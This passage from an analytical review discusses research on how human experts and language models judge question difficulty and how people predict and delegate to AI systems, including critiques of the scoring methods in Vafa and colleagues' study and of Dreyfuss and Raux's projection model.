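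Benton also calculated how much the experts' judgments would help predict the average mark on a question, as a percentage of the marks available. A correlation of *r* reduces the typical error to about √(1 − *r*²) of the error from guessing the same value for every question. At a correlation of 0.5, the error falls by only 13%. On these papers, the typical error fell from about 22 percentage points to about 20, and roughly a third of the questions were more than 20 points away from the prediction. These errors were measured after fitting the predictions to the real results, which removes any general tendency to expect too much or too little.

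Some older studies report much higher correlations, partly because their questions varied more in difficulty, which raises the correlation. Attali and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of about 0.8 for mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, while Curcin and colleagues found only 0.18 for one test on road haulage and passenger transport. Yet Benton calculated that the typical errors were similar, at 19 points for the SAT questions and 17 for the transport test. The correlation still matters to someone who only needs to find the hardest questions in a set, but a high correlation on a varied set doesn't mean that the same judges could rank questions of similar difficulty.

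Judges can agree on how difficult questions are and still be wrong. In the study by Curcin and colleagues, between four and seven judges ranked small sets of questions by difficulty for two vocational qualifications. The judges of both qualifications were consistent and largely agreed with one another, but for the transport qualification, their shared ranking bore little relation to what candidates found difficult. Averaging more opinions reduces the errors of individual judges but doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

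Examples of known difficulty seem to help people judge new questions. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale marked with questions whose success rates were already known, and the panel's average ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.73 with actual difficulty. Many panels go further and look at the results for the questions they are judging. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, studied 18 panels for medical licensing exams and found that judges generally disagreed less after seeing such data. Seeing the results may lead to a better pass mark, but ratings made afterwards are no longer predictions.

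### Judging the class instead of the question

Teachers know the pupils who will take a test, but this knowledge can distort how they see the questions. Güzel and Başokçu (2023), in *Knowledge about others' knowledge*, studied 38 mathematics teachers in the Turkish province of Izmir, who taught 86 sixth-grade classes with 2,608 pupils. The teachers had taught these pupils six hours a week for at least eight months. Right after the pupils took a short test modelled on the mathematics section of PISA, the teachers read it and estimated how many pupils in each class had solved each question, as well as the class's average score.

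The researchers sorted the questions by how many pupils solved them, and the classes by their average score. Each cell below gives the teachers' average estimate of the percentage of pupils who succeeded, then the actual percentage.

| Classes | Easy questions | Moderate questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 23 / 67 | 17 / 31 | 16 / 11 |
| Middle | 41 / 77 | 32 / 41 | 27 / 15 |
| Strong | 64 / 87 | 48 / 56 | 36 / 22 |

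Teachers of weak classes hardly distinguished between easy and hard questions. They expected a difference of about 7 percentage points, but the real difference was 56. Teachers of strong classes expected 28 points, but the real difference was 64. Güzel and Başokçu conclude that the teachers relied mainly on their opinion of the class and much less on the difficulty of the question.

Caution could explain part of this, because people who are unsure how hard the questions are will sensibly keep their estimates near the middle. But cautious teachers should also underestimate the differences between classes, and these teachers overestimated them. On the easy questions, their estimates for strong and weak classes were 41 points apart, while the results were only 19 points apart. On the hard questions, the estimates were 20 points apart and the results 11. This pattern supports the researchers'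 explanation, although the test had only two easy questions and four hard ones.

The teachers were much better at predicting the average score. They correctly predicted a gap of 17 percentage points between strong and weak classes, though they overestimated all the classes by about 8 points. Their estimates for single questions were too low on average. The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, since the expected score on a test is the sum of the expected results on its questions.

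### Expert blind spot

People who know a subject well often misjudge what beginners find hard. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot. It is a case of the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people to rely on their own knowledge when predicting what others know. Güzel and Başokçu discuss one explanation, which is that people start from their own answer and adjust too little for what the other person doesn't know.

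In the best-known example, from *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs about the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked mathematics teachers to rank algebra problems by difficulty. The teachers tended to expect story problems to be harder than equations that required the same arithmetic, but pupils did better on the story problems. Teachers see an equation as the same problem with the words removed, while pupils who are still learning the notation may find it easier to reason about wages and hours. The teachers' expertise led them to misjudge which problems were harder, not just how hard they were.

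Judges on exam panels also seem to use their own experience as a guide. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before estimating how candidates would do on them. The judges gave significantly lower estimates for questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. This may be reasonable, because a question that defeats an expert is probably hard for candidates too. Relying on their own experience is riskier for questions the judges find easy, because an expert's success is weak evidence that a beginner will succeed.

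Expert blind spot cannot explain all of teachers' errors. It would lead teachers to expect too much of their pupils, which is consistent with the Izmir teachers' overestimates on hard questions but not with their large underestimates on easy ones. Knowing less may even help people judge difficulty. Güzel and Başokçu cite a study by Wauters and colleagues (2012) in which students judged the difficulty of tasks better than teachers did.

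### AI models as judges of difficulty

Test designers would like to use AI models to estimate difficulty, because trying out new questions on pupils is slow and expensive. The models have the same problem as human experts, but to a greater degree, since they can solve nearly all the questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 language models to estimate how hard more than 4,000 questions were for people. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers then compared the models' difficulty rankings with those from real test-takers.

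The average correlation across the models and tests was 0.28. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had the highest, at 0.44. GPT-5, released four months later, reached only 0.34, although it solved more of the questions (about 95%, against about 91% for GPT-4.1). GPT-5's correlation was higher than GPT-4.1's on the medical exam (0.36 against 0.30) but lower on the other three tests. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5's correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the much weaker GPT-3.5.

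Models seem to need some understanding of the questions to judge how hard people will find them. The weakest model in the study, Llama 2 7B, had an average correlation of only 0.04. But beyond a certain point, models that were better at answering the questions were no better at predicting which ones people would fail.

The models' difficulty estimates were bunched together and too low, so the advanced models overestimated the test-takers. Like the judges of the transport exam, the models also agreed more with one another than with the real results, so asking several models does not replace asking a few pupils.

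Li and colleagues also told the models to play a weak, average or strong student. This typically changed the share of questions the models solved by less than one percentage point, so they could not convincingly act as if they knew less. Averaging the estimates from the different roles with the ordinary ones raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute the gain to averaging out noise, not to the model having learned to see the questions as a student would.

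*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, a July 2026 study, found that more capable models treated most items as easy. Its researchers asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, labelled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy. It gave the right label 37% of the time, while calling every question easy would have been right about 35% of the time. GPT-5 labelled no questions as hard. The two studies share several researchers and probably many of the same SAT questions, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

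The newer models' errors were more in the level of difficulty they assigned than in how they ranked the questions. On weighted kappa, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 at their default settings. Their rank correlations with the real difficulty levels were closer, at 0.40 and 0.50. Telling GPT-5 to play a weak student raised its kappa on a larger set of questions from 0.14 to 0.43 and its correlation from 0.38 to 0.50. For most of the other models, the same instruction made little difference or made their ratings less accurate.

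Being good at a task, then, does not mean being equally good at predicting who else can do it. The most accurate predictor in the July 2026 study was ConvBERT, a small, older type of language model that the researchers had trained on about 1,000 questions labelled with their real difficulty. Its predictions for new questions had a correlation of 0.63 with their real difficulty, slightly above the 0.60 that GPT-4.1 reached at its best setting and well above GPT-5.4's 0.40. ConvBERT had learned from the examples which kinds of question people find hard, without learning to answer them.

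## What people infer from one answer by a language model

An overseer can often use what an AI system has already got right or wrong, as well as the difficulty of a question, to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the simplest case, in which a person sees a model answer one question and then predicts whether it will get another one right. They call the rule people use to make this prediction the "human generalization function", written b(x | x′, f). Its value is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will get a new question x right after the person has seen its answer to question x′. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but may conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

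### The survey

Vafa and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions and was not told the name of any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks chosen because models did poorly on them.

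In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most people's estimates did not change. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom is little help in predicting performance on arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. This produced 18,480 examples, and the researchers then added 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people, for a total of 18,972. Because the researchers favored pairs likely to change beliefs, the data are good for studying which answers do so but exaggerate how often it happens.

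### Which answers change beliefs

BERT predicted, with an AUC of 0.81, which test pairs would change most respondents' beliefs. A simple statistical model reached 0.60 when given only whether the first answer was right, and 0.69 when also given whether the two questions came from the same task. People's inferences therefore depend in a predictable way on what the questions are about. These figures measure how well the models predict people's inferences, not whether those inferences about the AI are correct.

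The AUC would probably be lower for ordinary pairs, because the test left out the middle of the survey's own ranking, where pairs are hardest to classify. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of that ranking and one third from the bottom 1%. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that larger language models lose some of the information needed to predict people, because GPT-4 reached only 0.64. But GPT-4 saw just ten examples, while BERT trained on all 18,480. Among the models trained on the full set, the larger Llama 2 model did better than the smaller one (0.79 against 0.76).

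Wrong answers change people's beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both numbers may be too high, since BERT was trained on pairs that were unusually likely to change beliefs, but the survey responses show the same difference. One respondent explained a change by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

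Part of the difference may be surprise. If a person gives a model a 70% chance of success, a failure is 70 points from what they expected and a success only 30, so a failure should change their mind more. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports data that help separate surprise from a special sensitivity to failure. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten items each: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every item, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right on the next one.

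In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-analysed these 7,200 estimates and found that 67.3% were identical to the one before. Participants were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. After allowing for this, they were still slightly less likely to change it after a right answer than after a wrong one. Surprise therefore does not seem to explain the whole difference, although estimates already close to 100% have little room to rise. Participants who left their estimate unchanged may also have become slightly more confident but not bothered to move the slider, which could also have happened in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

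People carry some beliefs about an AI over between tasks that have little in common. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. The researchers treat this as a mistake because a rational person, in their view, would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the participants were using what looked like the same system throughout, and a system's record on one task can be weak evidence about another. In this experiment the evidence was misleading because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images.

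### How a more capable model can do worse

Wrong inferences matter when people use them to decide what to delegate. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the narrow model is only good for arithmetic, but sees the broad model do multivariable calculus and wrongly assumes that it can do all of mathematics.

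Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind:

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions delegated | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Share right | 100% | 67% |

The broad model can answer everything the narrow one can and more, but a third of its answers are wrong. It also gives twice as many right answers, so the user is not necessarily worse off. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the broad model scores 200 − 100*c* and the narrow one scores 100. The broad model is worse only if a wrong answer loses more points than a right one earns.

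The paper also proves a general version. If the stronger of two models correctly answers every question the weaker one does, some way of delegating questions makes the weaker one look better, unless the stronger model is always right or the weaker one is always wrong. In the proof, the user gives the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. This shows that the reversal is possible, but nobody would delegate like that on purpose, so how often it happens is an empirical question.

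Models sometimes have gaps as odd as the one in the example. Llama 2 70B (2023) correctly calculated an economic quantity, then failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, survey respondents who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it failed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use a concept they had just defined. The results were only modestly better in cases where a model had also correctly answered several questions about using the concept.

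A person may also delegate too much for reasons other than false beliefs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, considers workers who save effort by delegating while their organisation bears the consequences of the mistakes. In the model, these workers delegate some tasks they should do themselves, and the problem grows as the AI's reliability varies more from task to task.

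### Scoring models by people's beliefs

To find out whether real models mislead people in this way, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For one pair of questions, the score is:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right. The score is *b* if the model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, so it is higher for people who are confident in right answers and doubt wrong ones. The number α sets how much more doubting a wrong answer counts than trusting a right one.

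Each value of α corresponds to a rule for delegating. A person who delegates a question scores 1 if the model is right, and a person who keeps it back scores α if the model would have been wrong. If *b* is the person's probability that the model is right, the expected scores are *b* for delegating and α(1 − *b*) for keeping the question back, so the person should delegate when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

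The researchers averaged the scores over 500 random pairs of questions and divided by the highest score possible, so that a perfect match would give 1. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.393 |
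| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, has the best score at thresholds of 50% and 90% and the worst at 99%. Alpaca, a far smaller model, goes from last place to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and so people delegate too much to them when mistakes would be serious.

### Does the table support that conclusion?

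The researchers used BERT to estimate the beliefs in the table, which are not the respondents' own. BERT's input included the two questions and whether the model had got the first one right, but not which model it was. If GPT-4 and Alpaca both got the first question right, the estimated belief about the second was the same for both. Actual users usually know which model they are using and may have used it for months, so they could easily expect more of GPT-4 than of Alpaca from the start.

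The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and the scores come without margins of error. At the 50% threshold, where GPT-4 does better, the gap is 0.103.

More basically, the formula doesn't reward people for reporting their true probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right and α is 1. Someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but someone who says 100% can expect 0.70. Because the formula is linear in *b*, the best strategy is always to say 100% above the threshold and 0% below it. When α is 99, even someone who is 98% sure that the model will succeed would do best to say 0%. The formula is reasonable for scoring decisions about whether to delegate, but the researchers used it to score degrees of belief.

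At high thresholds, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model fails. If a model gets 80% of the questions right and α is 99, its failures carry 96% of the weight. The scores at the 99% threshold are therefore close to the average doubt about the answers each model got wrong. They imply that the estimated confidence in a correct answer averaged a little over 60% on the questions that GPT-4 failed, and only one or two points less on those that Alpaca failed. A person who delegates only when 99% sure would probably have delegated almost none of these questions to either model, so the scores do not measure how many mistakes a cautious person would have let through.

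A better model can even get a worse score at the 99% threshold because it is right more often. Suppose a person says 65% after seeing any right answer and 55% after any wrong one, whatever the next question is about. Suppose also that a model's success on one question tells us nothing about its success on the next:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 80% | 40% |
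| Person's average belief | 63% | 59% |
| Score at the 50% threshold | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Score at the 99% threshold | 0.38 | 0.41 |

This invented person greatly underrates the strong model and greatly overrates the weak one, yet the strong model has the worse score at 99%. Seeing more right answers from the strong model makes the person slightly more optimistic about every question, including the few that the model will fail. The two models' scores are close to those of GPT-4 and Alpaca, so the same thing may have happened in the study. If it did, the reversal is not evidence that GPT-4's failures were especially hard to foresee or that people trusted it too much.

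Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily and on which lower scores are better. With equal weights on successes and failures, cross-entropy does reward honest probabilities. GPT-4 then came out best by a wide margin (0.588, against 0.788 for Alpaca). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.693, which is better than the estimated beliefs scored for five of the eight models. This is better evidence of poor prediction than the headline result, though it mostly concerns the weaker models. With more weight on failures, GPT-4 was still best at the 95% threshold and became the worst only at 99%, where it scored 0.977 and Alpaca scored 0.938. Unequal weights bring back the original problem, because people can again score better by stating less confidence than they have.

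### Do people predict other people better?

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether people's inferences work better for humans than for language models. It used only high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Fifteen people supplied the human answers. Respondents made the same kind of prediction as in the main survey. They knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which.

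The researchers sorted 585 predictions by confidence into three groups: below 30%, between 30 and 70%, and above 70%. Greater confidence went with more right answers when the answers came from humans, but the relationship was less clear when they came from language models. Respondents were also right more often about humans than about models, whether they expected a failure or a success.

This fits the idea that people's intuitions about who knows what come from experience with other people. In MIT's news story about the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan says that language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". But the experiment covered only two kinds of question, and 15 people are a small sample. Hiding the source of each answer made the comparison fair, but it also kept respondents from using what they knew about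 AI. An overseer knows that the work comes from an AI and might make different predictions. The news story's claim that participants "did quite well" with humans and "much worse" with language models is stronger than this experiment can support.

### Evidence since 2024

No published study appears to have repeated the survey and scoring with models from 2025 or 2026. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is the closest, but its AI followed a script, so it can show how people revise their beliefs but not whether those beliefs are accurate for a current model.

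Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors affect what people will pay to use an AI. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, and the researchers arranged for it to fail on one, three or five. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

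For someone neither attracted nor put off by risk, those bids imply expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42%. The tool had succeeded 90, 70 and 50% of the time, so a 40-point drop in its success rate lowered the implied expectation by only 12 points. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and some of their caution may have come from doubt about their ability to do so.

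A replication with current models would need harder questions. GPT-5 solved about 95% of the exam questions in Li and colleagues' study of question difficulty. At that rate, a sample of 500 pairs would contain only about 25 failures, and the score at a 99% threshold would depend mostly on what people believed about those 25 questions.

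## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Vafa and colleagues found that one answer changes people's beliefs about the next in a fairly predictable way, but they didn't explain why some answers matter much more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge an AI much as a teacher judges a pupil. People assume that the AI has a single level of ability, as in the Rasch model, and that it finds hard what they find hard. The second assumption is human projection, which the paper expresses as a weighted average:

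perceived AI difficulty = λ · (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) · (AI difficulty)

The weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0, where a person knows how hard each item is for the AI, to 1, where the person assumes each item is as hard for the AI as it is for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ from how little people know about AI. Suppose an overseer has a vague impression of how hard an item is for the AI, and also expects AI difficulty to be close to human difficulty. The best estimate lies between the two, and the weight on human difficulty is

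λ = noise² / (noise² + gap²)

Here, noise is the typical error in the overseer's impression, and gap is how far the overseer expects AI difficulty to be from human difficulty. If the impression is typically off by two units and the expected gap is one unit, λ is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8. So it can be reasonable for a newcomer to rely heavily on human difficulty. The estimates go wrong when the real gap is much larger than the overseer expects.

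### Why an easy mistake is so damaging

Human projection affects where people expect an AI to make mistakes and what they conclude from those mistakes. Suppose an AI's ability on the Rasch scale is either +1 or −1, and an overseer thinks the two are equally likely. The AI then fails an item with a human difficulty of −2, which most people find easy. An overseer who assumes the item is just as easy for the AI would expect a high-ability AI to fail it 5% of the time and a low-ability one 27% of the time. On that assumption, the failure is nearly six times as likely if the AI has low ability, so the probability the overseer gives to high ability falls from 50% to 15%.

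Failing a hard item, with a difficulty of +2, lowers the belief much less. Even a high-ability AI would fail it 73% of the time, compared with 95% for a low-ability one, so the belief falls only to 43%. Solving the hard item raises the belief to 85%, while solving the easy item raises it only to 57%.

These conclusions are correct if the overseer is right about how hard the items are for the AI. Suppose instead that both items are equally hard for the AI, with a difficulty of 0. The table shows the overseer's belief in high ability after each result, for three values of λ.

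| Result | λ = 0 (correct) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the item people find easy | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Fails the item people find hard | 27% | 36% | 43% |
| Solves the item people find easy | 73% | 64% | 57% |
| Solves the item people find hard | 73% | 81% | 85% |

An overseer who assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard will overreact when it fails a task that is easy for people and underreact when it fails a hard one. The overseer will also be too impressed when the AI solves a hard task.

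### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their theory on 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. About 40 adults answered each question online, and the researchers measured its difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong, which averaged 30%. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly. It got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, including among the questions that almost everyone got right.

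In December 2023, 911 participants each solved ten of the questions and estimated ChatGPT's chance of getting each one right. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and participants earned more for accurate predictions.

| | Predictions about a person | Predictions about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 80% |
| Easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
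| Hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change per point of human difficulty | −0.65 points | −0.32 points |

The participants' average prediction for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but they expected too few errors on the easy questions and too many on the hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's results as unrelated to human difficulty. In the units of the table, the slope of its actual results was about −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.1, so a weak relation is possible, but probably not one as strong as the participants expected. Human difficulty explained only 12% of the variation in their predictions about ChatGPT, compared with 39% for predictions about people. Differences in participants' overall optimism explained more.

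The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people. This could mean that participants projected only about half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they thought it was better at mathematics, since difficulty makes less difference to an agent that solves nearly everything. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at the most optimistic tenth of the participants who predicted people's answers. Their slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which suggests that participants applied human difficulty to ChatGPT nearly in full. The comparison is rough because choosing the participants with the highest predictions also selects those who say 100% to almost everything.

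Participants had to solve each question before making their prediction, which probably made them more aware of its difficulty. An overseer who skims a list of tasks may think less about how hard each one is for people, and so be less likely to assume the AI will find the same tasks hard. Or the overseer may misjudge how hard the tasks are for people.

The researchers also tested how participants learn from a single result. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on a hard question, saw whether it had solved a different question, and then revised their estimate. The regression results imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

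Both differences are in the direction that the theory predicts, but oddly, difficulty mattered more for successes. An AI can solve a hard multiple-choice question by luck, so a success should be less informative than in the example above. With a 25% chance of guessing correctly, solving the hard item would raise the belief in high ability to only 61%, compared with 55% for the easy item. Failures would be as informative as before, so difficulty should matter much more for failures than for successes. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize directly between similar questions. Participants always had to predict the answer to a hard question, so a success on another hard question may have seemed especially relevant. If so, people don't reason only about general ability, and a mistake on an easy question may lower their expectations less than the Rasch example implies.

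### Using the AI for everything or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people may keep projecting human difficulty onto AI even after seeing many of its results, and designed a delegation game to test this. People solved 78% of the game's easy questions and 23% of its hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each type. The best strategy was therefore to give the AI only the hard questions.

A person who projects fully cannot make sense of these results, because an agent with a single ability should do much better on the easy questions. In the Rasch model, the ability that fits best is the one that gives the right total number of successes:

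| | People | AI | AI as seen with full projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions solved | 78% | 66% | 90% |
| Hard questions solved | 23% | 66% | 42% |

The last two columns have the same total, but the last one makes the AI look better than people at both types of question, so someone who believed it would use the AI for everything. A person who started by giving the AI only the hard questions would be even more impressed, because a 66% success rate on those would suggest 96% on the easy ones, and would soon delegate the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with full projection, using the AI for just one type of question is never a stable choice, while using it for nothing always is, because a person who never tries the AI never sees evidence in its favour.

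The theory also predicts that people will adopt a steadily improving AI too late, and then use it for too much. Suppose the AI's success rate is always the same for both types of question. It is worth using for the hard ones once this rate passes 23%, and for the easy ones once it passes 78%. A person who projects fully, and who has seen results for both types, would not use the AI at all until its rate reached about 50%, and would then use it for everything. However, the theory assumes that this person keeps projecting no matter how clearly the results contradict their expectations, and real people may notice the contradiction.

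In the experiment, participants made 60 choices, half on easy questions and half on hard ones. Each time, they gave the question to either the AI or a randomly chosen person and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end, they chose who would answer ten more questions of each type. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without reference to a human being. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken projection.

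Among those who saw Morgan, 34% used the AI for both types of question, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard questions, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. So even with the human-like AI, most participants worked out that it was better at the hard questions and worse at the easy ones. Using the AI for everything wasn't much worse than the best choice, with an expected 13.2 right answers out of 20 compared with 14.4. Using only people gave an expected 10.1.

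These results come from the second of two samples. The registration, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), specified 300 to 320 participants, and the first sample had 309. In the first sample, as in the second, fewer people used the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers think that many participants misjudged which questions were harder for people, since they did not have to solve them. For the second, smaller sample, the researchers labelled the questions "grade school" or "high school", and participants' choices improved as expected. The reduction in over-adoption is therefore better supported than the improvement in choices. Raux also planned to test, time and budget permitting, whether projection makes people use an AI too little, but the delegation results in the 2025 paper cover only over-adoption.

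It is less certain that the black box worked by reducing projection, because it also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, which could make them use it less. But the effect on over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for those expectations. Participants who thought Morgan was good at one type of question also tended to think it was good at the other, while for the black box the two beliefs were unrelated by the end. This fits the idea that a less human-like presentation helps people learn about each type of task separately.

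### Errors that no person would make

People also have expectations about which questions mean the same thing. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* notes that changes in phrasing or formatting that a person would hardly notice can turn an AI's success into a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux studied how parents react to such misunderstandings by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers already checked by people. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong subject.

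The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. In one pair, both users asked which brand of car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install it, and the other got advice on brands of baby food. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one misunderstanding was much stranger.

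They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more understandable errors and half saw the stranger ones. The stranger errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more understandable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, or only about 15 and 6 people.

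This is good evidence that people care about how strange an error is, even when it doesn't affect how useful the answer is, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to care. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful, but a strange error could still mean that a chatbot is bad at matching questions to answers. To show that the parents overreacted, a study would have to compare several chatbots and find that those with stranger errors were no less accurate overall.

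In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers might train AI systems to avoid the errors that damage trust most, instead of simply maximizing the share of good answers. If this brought an AI's errors closer to those people expect, overseers could predict them better. But it might also make users trust a system more without reducing its total errors.

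### A test that found little effect

In the diagram experiment that Anthis and colleagues presented in April 2026, bids were similar whether the tool failed on the simplest diagrams (23 cents on average) or the most complex (25 cents).

This result is compatible with the one from the mathematics experiment. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, or 10 percentage points in the expected chance of winning the 50-cent reward. In the mathematics experiment, failing an easy question lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than failing a hard one, which would be worth less than 3 cents. The diagrams also differed less in difficulty than the mathematics questions did. They had three to seven boxes, and some had a fork, so even the most complex were probably not very hard for people.

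Participants may also have learned something that the average bids don't show. Someone who sees the tool fail only on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. In surveys before and after the task, participants' expectations of AI performance fell significantly more when the errors were on simple diagrams. So human projection may have changed their beliefs without much changing what they were willing to pay.

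When the tool failed on half the diagrams, participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less if the failures were on the easy ones. After five easy errors, they also bid about 9 cents less than participants who follow AI closely. Perhaps people who follow AI find easy mistakes less alarming because they have already heard that it can fail at simple things, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". These results come from an exploratory analysis that compared many subgroups, so they need a study designed to test them.

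Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether an AI's errors fit what users expect and whether users can easily see the pattern in them. People readily rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the pattern was easy to see whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams, which may be why it mattered little that one pattern was less human-like.

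### Expecting AI to choose as people do

People also project their preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) describes a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people made nine economic choices, such as how much to bet or how much money to give away. They then predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average choice.

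In one problem, participants could give away some of their 100 tokens, and the recipient would get two tokens for each one given. Participants gave 29 on average and predicted that the AI would give 33, but GPT-4o gave 64. In all nine problems, the average prediction was only 8 to 20% of the way from what people chose to what GPT-4o chose. If the formula for perceived difficulty also applied to choices, these percentages would correspond to a λ of 0.80 to 0.92.

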